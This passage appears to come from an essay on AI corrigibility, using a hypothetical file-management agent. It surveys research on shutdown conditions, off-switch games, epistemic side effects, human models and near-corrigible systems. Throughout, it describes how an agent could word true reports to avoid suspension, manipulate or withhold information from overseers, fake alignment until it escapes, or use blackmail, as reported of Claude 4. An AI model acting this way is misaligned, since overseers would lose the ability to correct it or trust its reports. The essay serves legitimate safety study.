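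Designers can also limit what the agent can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by letting its agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm. This works only if somebody has set the boundaries correctly. An automatic reviewer also saves the overseer's attention, but its approval is not the same as hers. If it shares the agent's mistakes about what she wants, it may approve a request she would have refused, without her ever seeing it.

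### Leaving useful things for others

John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, suggested in 2025 that consideration for others might come from the structure of ordinary subgoals. Someone whose only goal is to bake a cake doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards. But if she has to fetch cocoa first, she won't break the eggs on her way out, because she needs them for the cake. Fetching cocoa is only one step in making the cake, so it comes with an unstated condition that she should not make the other steps harder.

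They then imagine a cook baking a cake in a busy restaurant. She doesn't know what later customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients or tools that another dish might need. Other cooks are working too, so she puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every job in the restaurant, so she leaves them available to the others instead of taking as much as she can.

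Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI whose goals are all of this kind, with no final goal above them. If much the same things are useful for most goals in the wider world, such an AI could leave those things available without knowing what anyone ultimately wants. It would also be predictable and keep others informed, as the cook does with the eggs. Wentworth and Lorell hope these habits amount to general corrigibility. Their proposal resembles the penalty on changing what an agent could achieve, but it protects other people's plans as well as the agent's own abilities.

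Harms objected that the cooks already share a goal. Two agents that know they share a goal will naturally coordinate and explain themselves, whether or not their immediate goals are subgoals. The story also leaves out the restaurant's owner, who directs the cooks towards that shared goal. Harms expected that such an AI, lacking a final goal, would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything, and he saw no reason for it to let people with other goals use them.

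Wentworth replied that the AI would build such things only where this did not interfere with other plans, and would leave them easy for others to use. Harms then restated the idea in a form he found more plausible. An agent can check each step against its final goal, or it can limit itself to small, local and reversible changes that are unlikely to upset any plan. If a natural set of such limits suits most goals, an agent could follow them without a final goal of its own.

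Nobody has yet shown that such limits exist. Another reader pointed out that a chef who closes a restaurant for renovation stops the other cooks from working for a while, although the restaurant may be better for it. The file agent faces the same problem if moving to a new server would lock everyone out of the shared drive for a weekend. It can't tell whether the move is worthwhile only from how much it disrupts people's work. A third reader observed that the cooks' good habits don't help the cockroaches, so somebody still has to decide whose plans count.

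The off-switch is a hard case for this proposal. A cook who shares the owner's aims has a good reason to stop when told to, but an agent without shared aims lacks that reason. It would have to treat the administrator's ability to suspend it as one of the useful things to leave available, even though she would use that ability to interrupt its plans.

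## What the overseers know, and how a model of them can serve manipulation

An agent can leave its suspend command intact and still escape correction, because somebody has to decide to use the command. For example, an administrator who doesn't know that a backup failed has no reason to interrupt a round of deletions. So corrigibility depends on what she knows as well as on how the agent responds to her orders, and much of what she knows about the agent's work comes from the agent.

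### When a person can be relied on to ask

Carey and Everitt built this into their conditions for shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown (H = 0 if she does), and the agent decides whether to comply. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is what the result is worth to her, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent has what they call shutdown instructability if it meets the three conditions introduced earlier, which they write formally as:

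- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U with S = 0 | I], then H = 0
- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0

The "do" in the obedience condition means the request is made whether or not its usual causes are present, so the agent must obey even requests the person would never ordinarily make. In the vigilance condition, I is the information she has when she decides. This condition applies to her, but the agent is responsible for making sure she meets it.

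For example, suppose a round of deletions is worth 10 to the administrator if the backup works and −200 if it has failed, which happens 10% of the time. Stopping the agent is worth 0. If the agent's log contains no information about backups, letting it continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 on average, so a vigilant administrator stops it every time. This keeps her safe, but she gets nothing from the agent. If backup failures are accurately recorded in the log, she stops the agent only when the backup has failed, and her average payoff rises from 0 to 9. A person can therefore be vigilant with almost no information, but better information lets her stop the agent less often.

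Now suppose the log has an entry every night recording that the backup ran, whether or not it did. The entry is then no evidence that the backup ran, so continuing is still worth −11. The expectation in the vigilance condition depends on what the agent actually does, not on what she thinks it does. If she trusts the log and lets the deletions go ahead, she is not vigilant, and the agent has failed the test even though it would have stopped as soon as she told it to.

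The test is more lenient about silence. If backups fail 1% of the time and the log never mentions the failures, continuing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. The administrator therefore counts as vigilant if she lets the agent continue, and the agent meets all three conditions even on a night when it knows the backup has failed. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown. By our calculation it can, as long as continuing is worthwhile on average. They guarantee her a non-negative expected result, which 7.9 satisfies, but an agent that told her about failures would give her 9.9.

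Carey and Everitt also proved a link with Turner's idea of non-obstruction. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when running it serves the person at least as well as shutting it down, and would still do so if her values and behaviour changed in any way that left her vigilant. The chatbot described earlier, which manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, fails this test. If the user's only wish were for the chatbot to obey, running it would be worth −1 and shutting it down would be worth 0.

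An agent that tried to follow these definitions directly would face a circular problem. To check that the administrator was vigilant, it would need to know when she *should* ask for a stop, which depends on her true utility function. But if it knew that function, it would hardly need her instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of her, or training the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans. They expect some existing methods to fall short because the theorem requires vigilance with probability one. The approach also requires constant supervision, which may be impractical.

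Making the agent indifferent to its button does not ensure vigilance either. Utility indifference allowed the file agent to neglect the link between the suspend command and its nightly job. A later version, causal indifference, fixes this. The agent plans for both a world where the administrator asks it to stop and one where she does not, and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. In the earlier example, neglecting the link gains 1 in one world and loses 1,000 in the other, so the agent maintains the link. But Carey and Everitt describe a case where both kinds of agent manipulate the person because the manipulative act earns them reward for unrelated reasons. With utility indifference, the person's average result is −1/4, which is worse than switching the agent off. A file agent might do something similar by writing a vague log because it is quicker to write.

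### When the agent has private information

In the basic off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the machine's action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each player knows something the other does not. In one example, which resembles the file agent's work, a user wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained a script to do it. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The assistant knows whether the script is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the script in each.

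| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 represents a crash, and the −1 represents a script that fails harmlessly. If the assistant always asks before running the script, she has to answer without knowing which kind of code it is. Saying yes is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

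They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and she agrees if she has version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve without further communication. So an assistant that shares her goals completely, and knows that she is perfectly rational, will still sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it. In one case out of four, it runs a script that she would have blocked if she had known what it was.

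If the assistant could tell her in a single word which kind of code it had, she could approve exactly the two good combinations, and asking every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. So can an assistant that knows nothing relevant beyond what its overseer knows. But an assistant that knows everything its overseer knows never needs to defer.

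Giving her more information can lead to less deference. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which averages 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also agree on version 1.1. The best plan is then for the assistant to ask only about type B and run type A without asking, which averages 1.33, compared with 1.17 for asking every time. The extra information made her better off by the payoffs in the table, but it also removed half of her chances to say no.

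Taking information away from the assistant can backfire too. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs defers in two of the three cases. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few.

More communication doesn't always help, either. Garber and colleagues constructed a game where the assistant may be in any of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks its overseer. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell her which rare situation it is in and acts alone in the common one, so it almost never asks. With three possible messages, it can describe every situation and goes back to always asking. By our calculation, the paper's payoffs leave the two-message plan tied with one where the assistant always asks, but shrinking the smallest losses by a quarter breaks the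 tie in favor of the two-message plan, so the conclusion holds.

The administrator can read only so much, which limits what a real file agent can tell her even though it can write as much as it likes. If she takes in only one line of a report, the agent is in much the same position as an assistant with a few fixed messages, and it may do best by using that line for the unusual cases and handling the routine ones on its own.

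Garber and colleagues also considered a person who ignores what the agent's question implies. Suppose the administrator oversees safe jobs worth 1, bad jobs worth −4, and mixed jobs worth 2 under good conditions and −3 under poor ones. Only the agent can see the conditions. If she can tell all three kinds of job apart, she refuses the mixed ones because they are worth −0.5 on average, and the average result is 0.33. If she can recognise only the bad jobs, she approves all the others. The agent then drops any job when conditions are poor, and the average rises to 0.5. An agent acting entirely for her benefit would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed if it could choose how much she sees.

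All these results apply to a single decision where asking takes no effort, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The agent also does what is best under the payoffs both players share. Its behaviour becomes worrying if those payoffs leave something out, such as the value to the human of staying in control.

### False and outdated beliefs

An agent can leave people misinformed without telling them anything. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes in what people know or believe that an agent causes although its objective does not call for them. For example, somebody eats the cake in the fridge, and another member of the household still expects to have it after dinner. A person's belief can become false in this way without changing. If the file agent moves the payroll folder on Tuesday, a clerk who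 knew on Monday where it was will now be wrong about where it is.

Agents can also cause ignorance, for instance by moving things to places nobody knows about. Even a true belief can do harm. Klassen and colleagues imagine a man who thinks the shopping mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. During a pandemic, his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and catches the disease.

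To discourage such effects, they extended the reward for considerate agents described earlier, which gives an agent credit for how well other people can do after it finishes. In the extended version, the reward for the final step is

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

The change is in V(h, s), how well the person can expect to do in situation s when she has observed only h. She decides what to try based on h, but whether it works depends on s.

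They tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves. Then a person comes in who did not see what the robot did and cannot see inside closed cupboards. The table shows how much worse off she is because of the robot.

| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes she sees everything | Robot that allows for what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
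| She needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and will check only one cupboard | She never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet and a sign warns of it | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The ordinary robot puts everything in whichever cupboard is quickest for it. The robot that assumes she sees everything chooses the cupboard that would be quickest for her if she knew where to look. Only the third robot puts each item back where she expects it, although this takes longer. It also walks around the warning sign, which the others knock over.

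The researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, so the experiment does not show that a robot could learn them. The robot also explicitly models only how well she will do, not what she believes. It therefore has no reason to correct a false belief that does not lower her expected reward. This is a serious gap for corrigibility, because the administrator may decide to stop the agent based on a belief that does not affect the rest of her work. Klassen and colleagues recommend modelling beliefs directly, and allowing for people who forget things, contradict themselves and miss obvious inferences.

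### How informing turns into steering

In the last of the kitchen experiments, the robot closes the cupboard door so that the person will not see the expired food. It predicts what she would do if she saw the food, and closes the door so that she does something else. The robot could not tell her that the food was bad, and few people would object to its closing the door. But an agent could use the same calculation to hide a folder of wrongly deleted contracts.

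To keep the administrator informed, the file agent has to predict what she will conclude from what it writes. Suppose it has changed 4,000 files, including 400 it deleted, and is considering three true reports.

| Report | Chance that she realises files are gone | Chance that she suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "4,000 files tidied" | 10% | 3% |
| A list of all 4,000 changes | 25% | 8% |
| "400 files deleted, 12 of them in use last month" | 95% | 40% |

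An agent trying to help her understand sends the last report, and one trying to finish its job undisturbed sends the first. An engineer who found these estimates inside the agent could not tell from them which report it would send. A rule against lying would not help, because none of the reports is false. The agent also cannot simply tell her everything, because the longest report is among the least informative.

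An agent may even manipulate someone and then try to correct for the effect. Suppose, to adapt another of Carey and Everitt's examples, that an administrator wants the drive sorted by department, client or year. If the agent manipulates her, she names the next scheme on that list instead of the one she wants. The agent gains slightly from manipulating her, so it does. When she then asks for "client", it infers that she wants "department" and sorts the drive that way.

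If the agent is right about how she responds to manipulation, she gets the scheme she wants and the expected result is a little above 2/3. If it has misjudged her response, it chooses wrongly and the expected result is −2/3, worse than the 0 from shutting down. An agent that did as she asked without manipulating her would get 2/3 whether or not it understood how she responds to manipulation.

### Where to draw the line

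Manipulating people ordinarily means influencing what they believe, want or decide in a way that bypasses their informed judgement. An agent cannot avoid influencing its overseer, since a good argument also changes her mind. Researchers differ on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Soares and colleagues ask that a corrigible system not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers, so their criterion depends on what the system is trying to do. Klassen and colleagues quote a similar definition of "user tampering". It covers recommender systems, which choose what people see online, when they change users' opinions, preferences and beliefs as part of a policy for keeping them engaged. An epistemic side effect, by contrast, needs no purpose. It counts as negative if it leaves someone worse off, or if false beliefs are bad in themselves. Carey and Everitt also consider only results,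 but a narrower set. Their conditions rule out influence that keeps a person from requesting a shutdown when she should.

The table applies three of these standards to things the file agent might do.

| What the agent does | An attempt to manipulate or deceive? | Keeps her from asking for a stop she needs? | Changes her beliefs to her disadvantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words its log to hide deletions that she should stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
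| Hides the same deletions by careless wording | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exaggerates risks so that she checks on it more often | Yes | No | Only if the extra checking is not worth her time |
| Flatters her to get more disk space, while doing excellent work | Yes | No | Only if she loses by it |

Carey and Everitt acknowledge gaps in their standard. An agent that meets their conditions could still influence someone's moods and preferences, or the instructions she gives about matters other than shutdown. It might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. It could also manipulate her into being vigilant. They defend the standard because people can test it without seeing inside the agent or assuming that the agent maximises anything. A test of intentions, by contrast, requires a theory of what it means for a machine to intend something.

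But their standard is also hard to apply, because a tester has to know when the administrator should have asked for a stop. The careless log also shows that a ban on attempts to mislead is too weak for an overseer, since she is no better able to correct an agent that misleads her by accident than one that does so on purpose. An agent would have to meet both standards to be corrigible in the sense of the 2015 list, and it needs a good model of her beliefs to meet the one about results.

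### The case for a poorer model

One response to this difficulty is to build an AI that knows little about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which Arbital calls a "behaviorist genie", must not model minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. The name comes from the psychologists who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside the head. Such an AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well. It would be much less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

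The design might make an exception for the programmers. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, good enough to understand their instructions but not to manipulate them psychologically. The file agent, for example, would know that the administrator wants the contracts kept where the auditors expect them, but not how she reacts to bad news.

The exception covers the overseer's goals, the first part of an overseer model, but leaves out most of what the agent would need to know to keep her informed. An agent that knew only her goals could not notice that she still trusted a backup that had failed. Designers could extend the exception to some of her beliefs, but the agent could then predict what she would and would not notice, and it would need the same ability to mislead her.

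The restriction would be hard to enforce. The AI would need a reliable way to detect whenever it was about to model a person, including while modelling something that people had partly shaped, such as any file on a shared drive. Human monitors could approve each new subject instead, but they could not keep up if the AI proposed a new one every second. Arbital acknowledges that most of the work on corrigibility would remain, and that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value.

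Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue more broadly that researchers should put more effort into AI that does not depend on human models. They use the term to mean models of how people judge things, such as what people approve of, as opposed to what they would want on reflection. They worry mainly that people learn less from checking an AI that has such a model.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a city's transport system and presents a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transport but little about people, the design's apparent quality is decent evidence that it is good. An AI that also knows what people approve of may have produced a design that suits the reviewers better than the passengers. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the student's score, the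 weaker it is as evidence of how well they know the subject.

For illustration, suppose one in five of the file agent's candidate schemes is good, and the administrator approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If the agent proposes schemes without regard to her tastes, a scheme she approves has a 69% chance of being good. If it has learned to present bad schemes so well that she approves 90% of those too, the chance falls to 20%, the same as before she reviewed the scheme.

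Keeping the agent ignorant would not remove this problem entirely. Whenever the overseer rejects a scheme and has engineers adjust the agent, the process favours versions whose mistakes she fails to spot. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when the agent is adjusted, while an agent with a model of her can tailor every proposal.

They also worry that a bug such as a sign error would probably do more harm in an AI whose objective concerns what people care about than in one whose objective concerns abstract puzzles. Outsiders could also pressure an AI that accurately represents people's values and tries to satisfy them by threatening what those people value. They describe modelling people as very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a small error in building a system to do one could produce a system that does the other.

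A critic of that last argument asked whether a police force should avoid predicting which crimes its detectives will solve, since software that does this would be close to a system for planning the perfect crime. Scott Garrabrant later explained the idea of closeness differently. He thought a system that models people might turn into one that manipulates them, but he was more concerned that the two would be hard to tell apart from outside. He thought engineers might learn to recognise whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could recognise whether a system thinking about people is doing so for the right reasons.

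### What a system without human models would lose

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant and raised a difficulty about oversight. People can judge a system by its results alone, or they can also judge its reasoning. Judging the reasoning could make the system much safer, but the feedback would also teach the system a great deal about the people who gave it. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system might reach good results by methods its overseers could not follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger. He thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk, and that researchers should keep working on both because neither was satisfactory.

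Shah also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect them for long. A system that knew only science might be safe while it was somewhat more capable than people. But if a far more capable one had goals that required resources, it would have a reason to find out who controlled those resources, and it could learn about people very quickly. He thought the task mattered more than the training method. A system for physics needs to know much less about people than one for marketing, and he favoured steering development towards tasks like physics.

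Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Arbital's entry that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth much thought for now. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could control only as long as it didn't think about people. If thinking about people were enough to make an AI dangerous, he would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

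This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance alone. It is weaker against the argument about checking, which applies even to a harmless agent. Once such an agent has learned what the administrator likes to see, her approval becomes less informative.

The most practical obstacle is that people want AI to do things for people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. A transport system has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. Someone would have to specify each useful task precisely without referring to people, and such specifications usually leave out something that matters. The administrator can ask for files "in their proper place" because she expects the agent to know how an office works, and without that knowledge it would need a rule for every folder.

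Kumar and Garrabrant thought that developers could still influence whether advanced AI came to model people. They noted that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading general-purpose systems on large amounts of human text, which is full of people explaining, persuading and deceiving one another. Such a system learns something about minds before anyone decides what it should know about its overseers. In the blackmail experiment described earlier, Claude 4 used a supervisor's affair against him, though no one had specially trained it to pressure people.

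Developers commonly train AI systems on human approval, which gives the systems practice at working out what people approve of. According to work by Lang and others (2024), cited by Garber and colleagues, a system can learn to make its work look good while hiding the flaws when the people giving approval see only part of what it has done.

For such systems, the remaining choice is mostly about what they learn about a particular overseer and what they can gain by using it. The administrator's company could withhold the records of her past suspensions from the file agent. This would make it harder for the agent to work out which wording keeps her from stepping in, but also harder to notice when she has misread a report. Alternatively, the company could have a separate system write the reports. That system could know how she reads a log and would gain nothing from letting the filing continue,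 but it would need accurate facts about the filing, many of which would have to come from the agent.

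## How demanding these capacities are for an early advanced system

An early advanced system would be one of the first AIs capable enough that failing to correct it would be serious. It might be excellent at some tasks and clumsy at others, so it matters which parts of a model of its overseers are hard to acquire. Some parts are very simple, such as knowing that the administrator wants the file agent to stop when she tells it to, as almost any overseer would. Other parts are difficult even for colleagues who have worked together for years to learn about each other.

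### Five capacities in order of difficulty

| Capacity | Example for the file agent | What corrigibility needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people want a machine to stop when they say so | The suspend command means "stop" | Tolerating a stop |
| Predicting objections to a plan | She would object if it moved the folder that holds the command | Leaving the off-switch alone, and building subsystems that also stop |
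| Tracking what people believe | She thinks last night's backup ran | Avoiding accidental deception, and reporting broken safeguards |
| Estimating what people would want if informed | She would halt the deletions if she knew the backup had failed | Helping with a correction that nobody has asked for yet |
| Treating its own reasoning as possibly flawed | Any of its estimates about her may be wrong | Staying open to correction when it is confident |

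This order reflects how much evidence an agent gets about each one. Nearly all overseers want their machines to stop on command, and they make it obvious. Objections vary from plan to plan, but people usually voice them. A person's beliefs depend on what she has seen, and they can become false without anyone mentioning it. An agent doesn't find out what she would want if informed until somebody informs her. Doubt about its own reasoning is hardest to learn from evidence, because the agent interprets the evidence with that same reasoning.

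A weakness in one capacity can make another less reliable. Suppose the backup has failed and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the administrator would find the deletions unacceptable without one. It expects her to stop nine out of ten rounds of deletions she finds unacceptable. If she knows about the failure and says nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. If she doesn't know, her silence is no evidence and the chance is still 50%. An agent that is good at predicting objections but bad at tracking beliefs would confuse the two cases.

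Estimating an overseer's informed wishes can give the agent a reason to disobey her, as in the earlier example of an administrator who stops a merger because she has misread a report. To be corrigible, the agent has to use that estimate to decide what to tell her, and still stop when she says so.

### The case that crude models are enough

Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, argued that an agent can manage the easier items with a rough model of people. His agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to correct it. When she presses the off button, it switches off because that is what she wants at that moment. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to treat the press as evidence about her deeper goals, so it need not become less deferential as it learns more about her.

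In Christiano's view, an agent doesn't need a very accurate model to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they dislike being lied to. The file agent, for example, might rate each possible action by how happy the administrator would be with it. If it considers writing a vague log entry because the vagueness would keep her from noticing something, she would object for that same reason. An agent that can work out that the entry would hide something from her should have little trouble predicting that she would object.

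Christiano also expects these predictions to improve as agents become more capable. If developers soon build systems that predict their overseers well enough to be corrigible, more capable successors should be able to do the same. Developers would have plenty of time to see whether this was happening.

This argument is strongest for deliberate interference. When an agent misleads its overseer by accident, its plan includes no reasoning about her beliefs that could alert it to the problem. Christiano's examples are also much easier than predicting when a particular user will intervene. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than half of the interventions on that task.

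Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, sketches a related design in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. His AI would score each plan on how well it achieves the task and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". This idea has to apply to the whole course of the plan, because an AI judged only on the final result could take control from people and give it back years later. Byrnes expects an AI to learn such concepts from books and videos, as people do, but he leaves open what it should do in strange situations where the concept no longer clearly applies. How the AI combines the two scores also matters, because under a simple weighted average, a valuable enough task would outweigh a loss of control.

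### The hard problem

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks it is very anthropocentric to call these predictions easy. A task can seem easy to people only because human minds are suited to it. Christiano replied that one can compare the difficulty of tasks without referring to human minds. In his view, judging whether a described plan misleads someone is a simpler problem than inventing a strategic deception.

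That reply concerns predictions about people, but it does not explain how an agent would come to distrust its own predictions. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which Christiano believes Yudkowsky wrote, addresses that question. It describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system that may contain undiscovered mistakes. If its calculations strongly favour a drastic action, the agent checks with its programmers first, and it recognises that it may be wrong about what they would say.

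An agent that only predicts people well would behave differently. Suppose the file agent is 99.9% sure that the administrator would approve a purge of old files. An agent that only predicts well would weigh the expected harm from the remaining 0.1% against the trouble of asking her. The agent in the entry would consider that the method that produced the 99.9% estimate might be broken, and that any check it ran alone might be broken in the same way. Adding more uncertainty of the usual kind does not produce this attitude, because an agent can resolve that uncertainty by itself and then stop deferring, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

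The problem is attractive because it may have a simple solution. Human values are complicated, but an AI that expects its makers to find faults in it might have much the same attitude if aliens were building it. The entry warns against relying on this attitude if engineers can only train it into a system and cannot write it down precisely enough to check. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reach extreme conclusions when it reconsiders the same principle after becoming more intelligent. The entry therefore recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI preserves when it modifies itself, with the general attitude as a backup.

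Christiano agrees that corrigibility may have a simple core, and takes this as a sign that machines can learn it easily. He sees about a 50% chance that researchers can state a clean and useful concept of it in advance. He is less worried about the principle changing, because he expects training to build it into how the agent reasons, rather than give the agent a rule it might later reinterpret. He concedes that learned corrigibility could still fail in situations unlike those in training, and that it cannot protect against such failures by itself.

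Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce behaviour that resembles corrigibility in tests but differs from it in ways that matter more as the AI gains power. A model trained on human text might also just be playing the part of a corrigible machine. They add that training for intelligence works against corrigibility, because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and the programmers' restrictions are obstacles too.

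The file agent's training might well reward it for getting past locked files and broken scripts. A revoked permission looks much like a broken script unless the agent represents who revoked it and why, so a better model of its overseers would help. The argument gives good reason to expect some tension between ability and deference, but it doesn't show that the tension must be overwhelming. Several capable models nearly always obeyed verified stop requests in the shutdown tests described earlier, although those tests are weak evidence about much more powerful systems.

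### Whether a nearly corrigible agent would improve

Christiano's argument does not require the first advanced system to be perfect. An agent with a distorted version of its overseer's values would normally build successors with the same distortion. But a corrigible agent that understands her preferences only roughly still knows that she would want it to understand them better, so it helps her correct it and tries to build successors that come closer to what she wants. Christiano compares the starting points from which this works to a broad basin, where a ball rolls towards the bottom from almost anywhere.

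Max Harms relied on a similar idea when he proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, but he does not consider a nearly corrigible AI safe. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, he imagined an agent that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about paperclips. Escaping from its developers would be very good for the 1% and very bad for the 99%. When Wiblin asked how anyone would know which preference would determine the agent's behavior, Harms answered that they would not know.

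A stray goal with a small weight matters little only if the agent has no opportunity to satisfy it on an enormous scale. Suppose an agent gives corrigibility a weight of 99% and paperclips a weight of 1%. If escaping lowers its corrigibility score by 1 and raises its paperclip score by 1,000, the weighted total changes by 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000, a gain of about 9.

Harms now thinks the basin picture hides a serious difficulty, which is that two agents can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently. In his hypothetical example, neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The last improvement would then require a completely different kind of system, and a change that large could easily make things worse. The basin picture assumes that small adjustments will keep moving a system toward perfect corrigibility, which nobody has shown.

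Harms also worries that developers will run out of visible faults to correct. If an agent has twenty flaws and tests reveal fifteen, it will pass every test once developers fix those fifteen, even though five remain. A mechanic who silences a grinding noise without fixing its cause will find out when the engine fails, but developers can't safely wait for a very powerful AI to fail. In Liron Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, whose arguments helped change Harms's mind, makes a similar objection to finding and patching errors. Harms thinks testing could still work if researchers had a good theory of how minds work, because they would then know what to look for.

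A weak system can also give false reassurance. In the same debate, Harms distinguishes a corrigible system from one that people can correct only because it is weak. Developers can change GPT-5's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whether or not it is disposed to let them. Christiano's early evidence would therefore have to include situations where the system could have resisted and didn't.

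The basin also depends on the agent understanding that it may be misaligned, since otherwise it has little reason to look for its own faults and report them. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin warns that an imperfectly corrigible AI might use the same understanding to pretend to be aligned until it could escape.

### What human text has changed

Some earlier proposals pictured an advanced AI that was good at engineering but understood little about people. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" was deliberately conceived this way. Such a system might be able to design a bridge before it could tell that its overseer had misread a report, and its developers would have to teach it even that people dislike being deceived.

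The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI systems trained on human writing have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes as such because they had no concept of it. Developers can at least aim an AI's motives at concepts it already has.

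Carlsmith thinks current models may well have strange motives underneath, and that stronger ones could too. He does not claim that understanding honesty will make a model care about it. But he sees more room for error in building an AI that follows instructions safely than one that people could trust with unlimited power. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use without judging every picture as a person would. Similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it rejected harmful options in all the situations it actually encountered. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than people.

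Training on human text partly answers the charge of anthropocentrism. Honesty may not be a simple concept for minds in general, but it is probably an easy one for a system trained on millions of conversations about it. However, the text describes people in general, so the file agent can't learn from it that this administrator was away on Tuesday and missed the alert about the backup.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

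Psychologists test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, with stories in which a character holds a false belief. In one such test in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), GPT-5 had to estimate where a character would look for an object. It gave a probability of nearly 100% to the container that fitted the character's false belief, even though it had information about where the object really was. The older GPT-4o was much less consistent.

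Models do worse when they have to notice for themselves that someone's ignorance matters. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Random guessing would score 50% on each question. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 scored 98.5% on what people knew, 64.4% on what they would do and 40.0% on whether their behaviour was reasonable. In at least a third of the stories, it answered the knowledge question correctly but still predicted the wrong action.

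For example, in one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even though the neighbour didn't know about the snake. A file agent that made the same mistake would assume that the administrator knew about the failed backup because the agent did.

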